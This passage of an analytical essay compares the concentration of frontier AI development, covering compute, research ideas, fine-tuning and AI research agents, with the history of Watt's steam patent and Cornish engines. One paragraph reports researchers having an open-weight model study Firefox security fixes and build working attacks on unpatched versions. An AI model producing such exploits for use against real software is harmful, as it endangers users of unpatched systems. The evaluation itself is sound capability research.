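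Five developers had roughly comparable amounts of compute at the end of 2025, yet one of them has set about seven records in ten. The main reason is that a near miss doesn't count as a record. In Epoch AI's ECI table as of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00 (uncertainty range about 158 to 169), just short of the 161.29 (about 158 to 170) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored in April. The ranges overlap too much to show which model was better, but only GPT-5.5 Pro's score counts as a record. A small revision would have given Anthropic another record, and Epoch does revise its scores. Astra's was 166 when Lee wrote *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* in September.

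Same-day releases also distort the count. Of the eleven models in the June table that set records between August 2025 and April 2026, nine came from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each together with a Pro version, so three launches produced six records. Anthropic's only record in those months, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 0.3 points more. Counting only the best model at the end of each day leaves seven records, six from OpenAI, one from Google and none from Anthropic.

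The lead has also passed from one model to another 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This count overstates how often one company overtook another, because it includes changes between models from the same company, such as when OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro replaced its GPT-5 in October 2025.

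A better measure for this layer is the number of developers within a stated distance of the best model. The table uses each developer's best score in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. To give a sense of scale, it converts points into months at 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the ECI frontier has advanced since September 2024.

| Distance from the best model | Roughly equivalent to | Developers within it |
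|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Under a month | 2: OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 7 points | 6 months | 4: also Google, Meta |
| 10 points | 8–9 months | At least 7: also Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot |
| 13 points | 11 months | At least 9: also DeepSeek, xAI |

Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese, so the wider count includes more countries as well as more companies. The first row is the one to use for finding which companies are leading, and the last row for finding how many could continue development if the leaders stopped.

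Which model leads also depends on the test. Lee points out that when Astra topped the ECI in September, it led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only level with Fable 5.1 on the ECI, in third place or lower. On another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a different Google model led until Fable 5.2 passed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A handful of developers are ahead of everyone else, but OpenAI's 70% mostly measures how often it finished narrowly first.

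### How much of the frontier money can buy

If compute largely determines which companies reach the frontier, the number of frontier developers depends on how many can pay for it. If private know-how determines this instead, a rich newcomer could still fail. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and private know-how in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

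They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with a regression:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y / (1 − y)). It equals 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73% and 2 for 88%, so it accounts for gains getting harder as a score nears 100%. Training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). The period effect captures improvements that the whole field came to share, across three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect captures whatever made one company's models consistently better at a given amount of compute, such as better data or engineering. The remainder is specific to each model.

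Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent increase in compute. The effect for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, was 0.69. Since 0.69 / 0.79 is about 0.88, and 10 to the power 0.88 is about 7.5, improvements in shared methods since the first period had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. By the same calculation, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 60 times as efficiently. The claim that some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others comes from this calculation. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

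Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects explained 14%, while 47% was specific to individual models. The breakdown was different at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues compared the best models of the first and last periods. Meta's Llama 2 70B, from the first period, scored 30.2% after correction for guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from the last, scored 84.6%.

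| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times more training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 |

Compute alone could account for more than the whole gain, because GPT-4.5 used its compute relatively inefficiently by OpenAI's standards. The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, instead refers to compute's share of each top model's estimated score. That share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5.

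Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Small developers therefore contributed a great deal to reducing the compute needed for modest capabilities, even though none came near the top score.

The regression explains the gap between the best models of 2023 and 2025 better than it explains rankings among rivals at the same date. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute in late 2025, so compute cannot explain why one set far more records than the other. The developer effects don't settle that question either, because the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are positive but have standard errors nearly as large as the estimates themselves. The data are therefore compatible with no special advantage.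 The large and precisely estimated advantages belong to Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which has set an ECI record. Some of their apparent efficiency may come from training small models on the output of a large "teacher" model, since a small model's compute figure omits the compute used to train the teacher.

The estimated effect of compute assumes one slope for models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues ran the regression on 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. With that slope, 5,000 times more compute would account for about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point gain, or roughly two thirds, and the gain from shared methods would be about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Sixty-one models are too few for a precise estimate. Compute is still the largest factor on these figures, but the 80–90% estimate is better treated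 as the top of a range.

The data have other limits:

- The main results rest on one benchmark. A repeat with a set of hard mathematics problems gave a lower share for compute at the frontier, 73–75%, and an 11-fold gain from shared methods.
- The compute figures for 16 large proprietary models, GPT-4.5 among them, are outside estimates. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them and still found compute to be the largest factor. In the table for that check, however, the parts of the frontier gain add up to 1.2, while the printed total is 2.5, so the check is weaker than it should be.
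- The sample leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. One of these, OpenAI's o1, held the ECI record when GPT-4.5 appeared, so the analysis does not cover the actual frontier of early 2025.
- The sample ends in March 2025, before 15 or more of the ECI records.

Even with these reservations, the result suggests that a few companies lead because only they can pay for development. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that only they know how to do it. If so, a rich newcomer could challenge them more easily than if their lead rested on know-how, but everyone else would find it harder.

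### Research staff and published ideas

Research staff are harder to count than chips. The ideal measure would be each company's share of the people able to design and run large training experiments, but scholars often use the authorship of papers as a substitute. Marciniak cites a study by Ahmed and Wahed of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. As deep learning (the family of methods behind current AI) spread, large technology firms and elite universities produced a growing share of the papers, while the share from lower-ranked universities fell. Marciniak also cites Stanford's figure that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023.

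Both findings concern the move of research from universities into companies, which resembles the earlier move of American inventors into corporate laboratories. Neither measures how many companies are involved, since "industry" could mean five firms or five hundred. Authorship is also an unreliable measure for the largest developers, because a company that stops publishing appears to have lost its researchers. And any count of people omits the research that AI agents now do inside these companies.

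One way to measure how concentrated ideas are is to trace where a successful model's methods came from. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 innovations used in the main phase of training two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the papers that introduced them. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. The other 12, or 71%, came from elsewhere, and Barnett thinks this share understates the outside contribution because developers tend to cite their own work. By this measure, the knowledge behind a leading model came from many places, although one company trained it.

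Barnett mainly wanted to know how much compute each innovation had needed, so he added up the operations in every experiment that each paper described and recorded the hardware. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could show that they worked without training a full model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

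He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have made with limited computing power. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Contributing a useful method can therefore take far less computing power than leading the field. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

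The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the total computation required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware required grew about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers have been spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. That would be less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had in 2025, but far more than most university groups could own.

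Several of the study's limits make small groups look more capable than they are. Barnett could count only the experiments that authors reported, so failed attempts are missing. He also left out later tests of whether a method still works at large scale, which often take much more compute than the original experiment, and he could not include methods that the closed laboratories keep secret. However, the study may also understate what small groups can do, because researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

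Cheap experiments don't guarantee dispersed inventors either. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which needed only eight chips. A large company can employ people who work on small machines, much as a rich manufacturer could employ a mechanic with a bench and a file. Barnett's figures show that small groups could afford about half of these innovations. The DeepSeek-V3 count shows that a developer at one company relies on ideas from many others.

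### Users and adapters as tweakers

Use is the most dispersed layer of AI. OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 about half of its compute went to running its products rather than to research and training. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use language models mostly for reviewing literature, writing and coding.

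Most AI users are not tweakers in Meisenzahl and Mokyr's sense, although some people take these numbers to mean that AI has many tweakers of its own. A biologist who drafts a paper with a language model is using a machine, and a company that connects a model to its customer records is doing the work of an implementer. That work takes skill. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Somebody has to choose the tasks, check the results and repair the failures, but none of this improves the model itself.

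How far an outsider can go beyond this depends on the access the developer allows. Epoch's ECI table lists four kinds of access, each shown here with an example. An API is an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

| Access | Example | What an outsider can change | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, unrestricted | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | The parameters, through further training, and the software that runs the model | The original training run |
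| Open weights, restricted use | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | The same, within the terms of the licence | The original training run and the terms |
| API | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Instructions, documents, connected tools, and any further training the developer sells as a service | The parameters, the price and the right to withdraw access |
| Hosted, without an API | xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta | Little beyond what the user types or uploads | Nearly everything |

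The AI developers who most resemble tweakers work with open weights. They usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples so that it does a particular job better. In the data behind their regression, Mertens and colleagues traced 770 models on a public leaderboard to 211 base models, so at least 559 of the 770, or 73%, were adaptations of existing models. Each base model accounted for between three and four entries on average.

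Fine-tuning can change a model's style, its specialist knowledge, the tasks it does reliably and the requests it refuses, but it adds little to the scale of training. Where Mertens and colleagues knew the amount of data used in both stages, fine-tuning usually added only modestly to the original training data. Compute explains most of the difference between weak and strong models at the frontier, so developers who fine-tune a mid-sized model cannot expect to turn it into a leading one. They also inherit the model's original design and any gaps in what it learned.

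An experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues shows what outsiders can do and what limits them. Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, study published security fixes for the Firefox browser and build attacks on versions that had not yet received them. The model succeeded against six versions, for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome, though the researchers thought better prompting or a stronger model might change that. Outsiders can improve the prompting themselves, but they have to wait for someone else to train a stronger model.

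William Murdoch could alter Watt's engine itself, and his improvements could go into the next one. Someone who builds on a closed model improves only their own product, and the developer can ignore the improvement or copy it. People who adapt open-weight models can change the model itself, but they rarely have the means to build the next one. The closest match for Murdoch is a researcher whose published method ends up in a developer's next training run, as happened with 12 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3. If everyone who uses or customises a model counted as a tweaker, AI would have far more tweakers than industrial Britain did. But the people whose work improves the underlying technology are a much smaller group, and many of them already work for the large developers.

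## Judging the effect on the pace of progress

Whether many independent inventors or a few rich companies make faster progress depends largely on how different their approaches are and on whether they share their results.

### Many searchers or one large group

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of working. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three attempts and 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%, with thirty. If an attempt takes a year and everyone tries something new after a failure, a lone searcher needs ten years on average, three searchers need 3.7 years, and thirty need just over one.

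This calculation requires the number of independent attempts, but people tend to enter the number of inventors. Thirty workshops that copy three designs between them are making three attempts, so if each attempt has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%. The result also depends on funding. If splitting a budget thirty ways cuts each attempt's chance from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the thirty succeeds is only 26%, about the same as for three well-funded attempts. A forecaster should therefore count distinct approaches with enough funding to work.

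Extra searchers also bring diminishing returns. In the example, thirty searchers find a solution about 9.6 times as fast as one, because several of them often succeed in the same year and one success would have been enough. Economists describe this with a research production function, an equation that relates the rate of progress to the effort that goes into research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard version:

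rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is research labour and A is the technology's current level, which for AI is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers add to progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, while at λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to do so. The exponent on A shows whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder.

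We can compare one group of 100 researchers with four groups of 25. Every group starts from the same level of technology, and λ is 0.5.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Improvements available to each group per year |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 100^0.5 | 10 |
| Four secretive groups of 25 | 25^0.5 | 5 |
| Four groups that share, but half their results are duplicates | 4 × 25^0.5 ÷ 2 | 10 |
| Four groups that share, with no duplicates | 4 × 25^0.5 | 20 |

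If the four groups keep their results secret, splitting up the researchers halves the pace of progress. If they share their results, splitting up slows progress only if more than half of the results are duplicates. The figure of 20 is a ceiling, and it is realistic only if large groups waste effort in ways that small groups avoid, for example because everyone follows one manager's hunches. If λ is low because good ideas are scarce, the four groups will mostly find the same ones.

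A large group has a further advantage when experiments need a lot of compute. If a useful experiment needs 50 units, one group with 100 units can run two, while four groups with 25 units each can't run any. AI developers do use a lot of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Extra researchers might make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments that need less of it, but a study of this trade-off cited by Cunningham and colleagues was inconclusive.

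### The Cornish pumping engine

Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, provides a historical test because its engineers worked on the same machine, the steam engine, first under one firm's patent and later with openly shared results. Steam engines pumped water out of the county's copper and tin mines. Coal was shipped from Wales and was expensive, so mine owners wanted engines that saved fuel. They compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal.

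In 1769 Watt patented the separate condenser, a second vessel for cooling the steam, which saved fuel by letting the main cylinder stay hot. Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. Between 1777 and 1801 Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, installed 49 pumping engines in Cornwall. They charged each mine a yearly fee equal to a third of what it saved on fuel compared with the older Newcomen engine. According to Nuvolari, the mine owners welcomed these terms at first and later found them oppressive. Cornish engineers could not use their own improvements, because Boulton and Watt refused to license the condenser.

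Progress did not resume when the patent expired. For about ten years the owners enjoyed their savings and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal that reported the design, operation and duty of each engine. It was known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, after Joel Lean, who compiled it. In 1812 Richard Trevithick put up a pumping engine that combined Watt's condenser with high-pressure steam, and he let anyone copy it.

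The table gives duty in millions. The figures come mainly from Nuvolari. The dates for Watt's engines come from *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), published by FEE, an American free-market foundation. The average for 1798 comes from Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry.

| Date | Best engines | Average engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 9.5 (Newcomen type, improved by Smeaton) | – |
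| 1777 | 18 (Watt's early engines) | – |
| 1790s | 26 (Watt's mature design, by 1792) | 17 (1798) |
| 1821 | 47 (Cornish high-pressure type) | 28 |
| Early 1840s | Over 100 | Over 50 |

Nuvolari defines a bushel as 84 pounds of coal and FEE uses 94, so comparisons between sources could be off by about 12%, which is small compared with a fourfold improvement.

The choice of dates matters much more. FEE reports that duty rose by 3.8% a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5% a year from 1814 to 1852. These rates are the total percentage rise divided by the number of years. The compound rates are 2.3% and 3.9%. The later rate also starts from Watt's 26 million, although FEE puts the best engine of 1814 at 55 million. Starting from 55 million gives a compound rate of 1.8% a year, slower than in the earlier period. So the comparison depends on whether Trevithick's leap counts as a result of openness.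 FEE's 55 million is also hard to reconcile with Nuvolari's figure of 47 million for the best engines seven years later.

The average duty, which depends less on one remarkable machine, rose from 17 million in 1798 to 28 million in 1821. If it did not rise until 1811, as Nuvolari's account of neglect suggests, the increase took ten years, at about 5% a year. Over the next two decades or so, the average rose by about 2.5% a year. Watt's improvements had also raised the best duty by about 5% a year between 1772 and 1792. But the best duty then stopped rising until his patent expired, whereas the Cornish engineers kept improving their engines for more than thirty years.

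As with Cleveland's blast furnaces, sharing helped because nobody had a theory that could replace trial and error. Arthur Woolf and James Sims also kept building two-cylinder engines after most Cornish engineers had settled on one cylinder, which made it less likely that the whole county would end up refining a mediocre design.

Mine investors and engineers had good reasons to accept this collective invention. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when any mine's engine improved. Engineers worked from one commission to the next, and a high duty reported in the journal advertised their skill. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari adds that mine owners avoided patented engines. When Woolf offered his patented design in return for a share of the fuel savings, most owners waited for the patent to expire in 1818. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from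 9.4% in the years up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers led the field.

Still, the journal and Trevithick's engine appeared within about a year of each other, so nobody can separate their effects. Copper mining was also expanding, which gave engineers more engines to build and more chances to experiment. When mining declined after the 1850s, average duty fell.

As a rough comparison, the rest of Britain favoured Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s, which suggests that something particular to Cornwall explains the difference. But expensive coal was also particular to Cornwall, and contemporaries complained that northern manufacturers cared little about fuel. Publishing results helped people who were already looking for them, but some engineers refused to believe them. In 1838 G. H. Palmer argued that the reported duties exceeded the limits that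 nature had set for steam.

The Cornish case is better evidence about secrecy and vetoes than about the number of inventors. Cornwall already had able engineers in the 1790s, but they could not use the condenser or see one another's results until later.

### Whether Watt's patent held steam back

In *James Watt*, an excerpt from their 2008 book *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, the economists Boldrin and Levine use Watt's patent as their opening case against patents in general. They ask whether it set back the Industrial Revolution "by a decade or two" and blame it for delaying the high-pressure engine by about 16 years. Their main example is Jonathan Hornblower, who patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781. By their account, it was much more efficient than Watt's, but it used a separate condenser, which allowed Boulton and Watt to take him to court. Boulton and Watt won in 1799, and nobody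 revived the two-cylinder principle until Woolf in 1804.

Boldrin and Levine also calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while Watt's patent was in force and more than 4,000 a year over the next thirty years. The difference is large because they compare horsepower added instead of growth rates. Their notes give totals of about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and 35,000 in 1800. They take 100,000 for 1815 as the midpoint between 1800 and 1830, which implies about 165,000 in 1830. On these figures, total horsepower grew by 5.0% a year before 1800 and 5.3% a year afterwards, so the spread of steam power hardly sped up when the patent expired. The earlier period also begins nine years before Watt had a patent.

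Their evidence on fuel is stronger, though probably exaggerated. They report a fivefold gain in efficiency between 1810 and 1835, but average duty only tripled between 1798 and the early 1840s, and the duty of the best engines roughly quadrupled between 1792 and the early 1840s. A fivefold gain probably requires comparing an ordinary engine at the start with one of the best at the end. Nuvolari nevertheless agrees with the main charge, as he considers the patent broad and its effect on steam innovation highly detrimental.

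George Selgin and John Turner have disputed the charge several times. In *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), they object that an early version of it rested on a distorted summary of the history. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt’s Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), they accept that high-pressure steam developed only after the patent expired, but they attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They even suggest that the patent hastened the high-pressure engine, because it gave Trevithick a reason to find a design that avoided Watt's claims.

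In *Intellectual Steam* (2010), the economist Richard Langlois summarises Selgin and Turner's argument that English law did not allow a patent on a general idea, so Watt could own the condenser but not the use of steam. Langlois finds this persuasive. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* adds archival evidence that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. This is hard to reconcile with Nuvolari's account of refusals, unless Boulton and Watt changed their policy over time.

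The two sides may be right about different engines. A patent on the condenser was enough to stop Hornblower, whose engine needed one, but an engine that ran on high pressure alone did not need a condenser. The idle years after 1800 also suggest that the patent was not the whole explanation. Boldrin and Levine note that several inventors waited for the patent to expire and brought out new engines by 1804, but fuel efficiency in Cornwall did not start rising rapidly until the next decade.

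Even a long delay might have made little difference to economic growth at the time. Langlois cites a calculation by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1% lower if Watt had never invented his engine. The calculation stops in 1800, so it leaves out the later railways and steamships. But it does give an estimate of how little a major technical advance could add to economic growth at first.

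### Frey's case and the cost of compute

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, extends his Soviet comparison to market economies. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving production processes. Japan then stalled when the centre of innovation moved to software. In much of Western Europe, the planning and coordination that had helped the region catch up after the war likewise became an obstacle in the computer age. In the United States, competition law forced open the markets of IBM and AT&T to new firms. Frey concludes that large, coordinated organisations are good at refining a known technology, and that breakthroughs come from decentralised exploration.

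He applies this to AI by comparing test scores. Large language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning. A leaner method called program search, in which software tries small programs until one fits the puzzle, scored more than 20%. These scores are now out of date. In *Claude Opus 5*, the ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) reported that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the original version of the test.

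The newer score only partly refutes Frey. Developers reached it both by making the same kind of model bigger and by training models to reason at length before answering, so exploration did matter. But the companies that Frey expected to shift to refining existing methods did much of the exploring.

The main objection to applying Frey's argument to AI is that performance at the frontier depends heavily on compute that only a few companies can buy. If a hundred groups split one company's compute equally, each would need methods a hundred times as efficient to match the company. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, the entire field takes a little over four years to achieve a hundredfold gain, and at the highest rate they cite, tenfold a year, it takes two. A small group might achieve such a gain once, but that is a poor basis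 for a forecast. Some methods also work well only at large scale, where small groups cannot test them.

Frey's argument applies better to ideas than to finished models. Small groups could have afforded about half of the innovations that Barnett traced, and DeepSeek took most of its methods from outside. Progress could therefore benefit from dispersed research even if only five companies can train the largest models, but researchers would have to publish and employees would have to be free to change jobs. Frey warns that non-compete clauses restrict the flow of tacit knowledge. Under such a clause, Peter Ewart might have stayed at Watt's firm.

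Like Frey's worry, Mokyr's worry about contestability suggests that concentration could slow progress, because an approach that a dominant company rejects may never be tried. But Mokyr also doubts that anyone can predict AI's effects yet, so his comments are a reason to pay attention to barriers against new firms, not a prediction that concentrated AI will advance slowly.

### AI agents as researchers

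The contrast between a few companies and many tinkerers would weaken if a company could use AI systems as tinkerers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents running at once. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Anthropic also reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising the work. The company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

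By headcount, 30,000 agents would match Meisenzahl and Mokyr's "tens of thousands" of skilled British workers, but the comparison means little because an agent may exist for a few minutes and do one small job. How much the agents add to research matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers who estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Staff at Anthropic estimated their own gain at about fourfold. Models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they often failed at complex debugging.

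More productive research could also feed on itself. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models find better methods faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of researchers, compute and other outside inputs stays fixed. Their condition multiplies three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

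The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both triple each year, so this term is 1. They estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The middle term must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

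To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9%, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This is less than the 15% needed, so on these figures the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

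The comparison is sensitive to its assumptions. The table starts with the published estimate and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 15% | 9% |
| Productivity doubled instead of quadrupling | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |

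Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, which favours the second row. A speed-up in engineering also overstates the speed-up in research as a whole, since research needs compute as well as labour. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, and an average over 16 points would hide a recent increase. The needed gain is uncertain too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than they assumed and the needed gain is higher. The 15% and 9% are therefore useful for showing what to measure, but are weak evidence that an acceleration is far away.

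An acceleration could also be temporary. If two steps each account for half the cost of training a model and agents make one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, and then progress stalls unless the agents can also improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Shortages of compute for experiments, good data or human judgement could end an acceleration in the same way.

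The condition doesn't depend on the number of companies, because it concerns percentage changes within a loop. If a company met it, its progress would depend much less on how many people were inventing elsewhere, and the British precedent would be a less useful guide to its pace. Below the threshold, agents are more like extra research staff, and how widely they search still matters.

### Many copies of one model

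Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they are likely to find the same ideas promising. Suppose again that a problem has thirty possible approaches, each with a 10% chance of success. A thousand researchers with different training and motives might try all thirty, which gives a 96% chance that at least one works. If 30,000 agents rank the approaches alike and all work on the top three, the chance is 27%. Having more agents gets those three approaches finished sooner, but the other 27 approaches go untried.

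Frey gives two historical examples of this worry. A language model trained on the writing of 1633 would have reproduced the belief that the sun goes round the earth, and one trained on nineteenth-century writing the belief that people could not fly. Most educated people at the time would have shared these beliefs. But in any population a few people disagree with the consensus and act on their disagreement, whereas copies of one model may all tend to reproduce the consensus. The examples fit a model that only imitates text, but they are less convincing for an agent that can run an experiment and learn from the result.

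Companies can also make their agents differ by assigning each a different approach, giving each different background reading, or mixing several models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly relative to people's ideas. But ratings of individual ideas don't show whether a large number of agents would produce many different ideas or repeat the same few.

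Agents can share every result immediately and have no trade secrets to keep from one another, an advantage the Cornish engineers would have recognised. This should make them good at steady improvement wherever results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in such areas, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing a new kind of model, which takes a lot of resources to test. Cornwall's engineers also had an easy test, the monthly duty figures. Their gains slowed after about 1846, once they had made most of the improvements their design allowed.

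A company's agents also depend on one budget. Woolf could leave his job at a London brewery and try his engine in the Cornish mines. If a company declines to fund an agent's experiment, the agent can't take the idea to a competitor. A company with 30,000 agents may therefore try fewer things than one would expect from that number. It could test this by giving the same open problem to a hundred agents and a hundred human researchers and counting the distinct approaches each group tried.

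## Judging whether progress comes in jumps

A technology can appear to leap forward because an inventor has an unusually good idea, a machine does far more than its predecessor, a company releases a year's work in one day, or a product becomes cheap enough for millions of people to want it. People who fear a few dominant AI companies usually worry about a sudden gain in capability. But their evidence is mostly the dates and scores of public releases, so a forecaster has to distinguish these kinds of jump.

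| Kind of jump | What to measure | How it can happen without the others |
|---|---|---|
| In ideas | Share of all improvement that comes from the largest few methods | A new method starts out no better than the old one and needs years of refinement |
| In capability | Gain of the best existing machine or model, released or not, over the earlier trend | Many small improvements together cross a threshold |
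| In public releases | Gap between the best product available before and after a release | A company makes steady progress but holds it back |
| In economic effect | Change in cost, output or use | Steady improvement finally makes a product cheaper than its rival |

Fluid catalytic cracking, a way of making petrol from heavy oil, was a brilliant idea with little immediate economic effect. When refiners first used it in 1942, it was no more profitable than existing processes, according to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, and realising its potential took fifty years of smaller improvements. By contrast, a gradual increase in the range of aircraft led to a sudden drop in the fastest time for crossing the Atlantic, because aircraft were much faster than ships well before they could make the crossing without stopping.

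### The case for many small advances

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, debated the future of AI on a blog in 2008. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, as the Industrial Revolution had, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. His main argument was that AI could improve itself, the feedback loop whose threshold Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

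Hanson argues that the main reason to expect one team to leave all the others far behind is that AI progress might be lumpy, arriving in unusually few, unusually large advances. But research on innovation in general finds that most of its value comes from many small advances, and he thinks computer science and AI have followed the same pattern so far. He therefore expects even very rapid AI progress to be spread across the world, though he accepts that there have been exceptions to the pattern, such as nuclear weapons.

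In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, Hanson gives the example of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. He recalled from memory, without giving figures, that speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly and that the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. His explanation is that a big insight usually needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads out its effect. Watt's engine fits this explanation, since it depended on Wilkinson's accurate cylinders.

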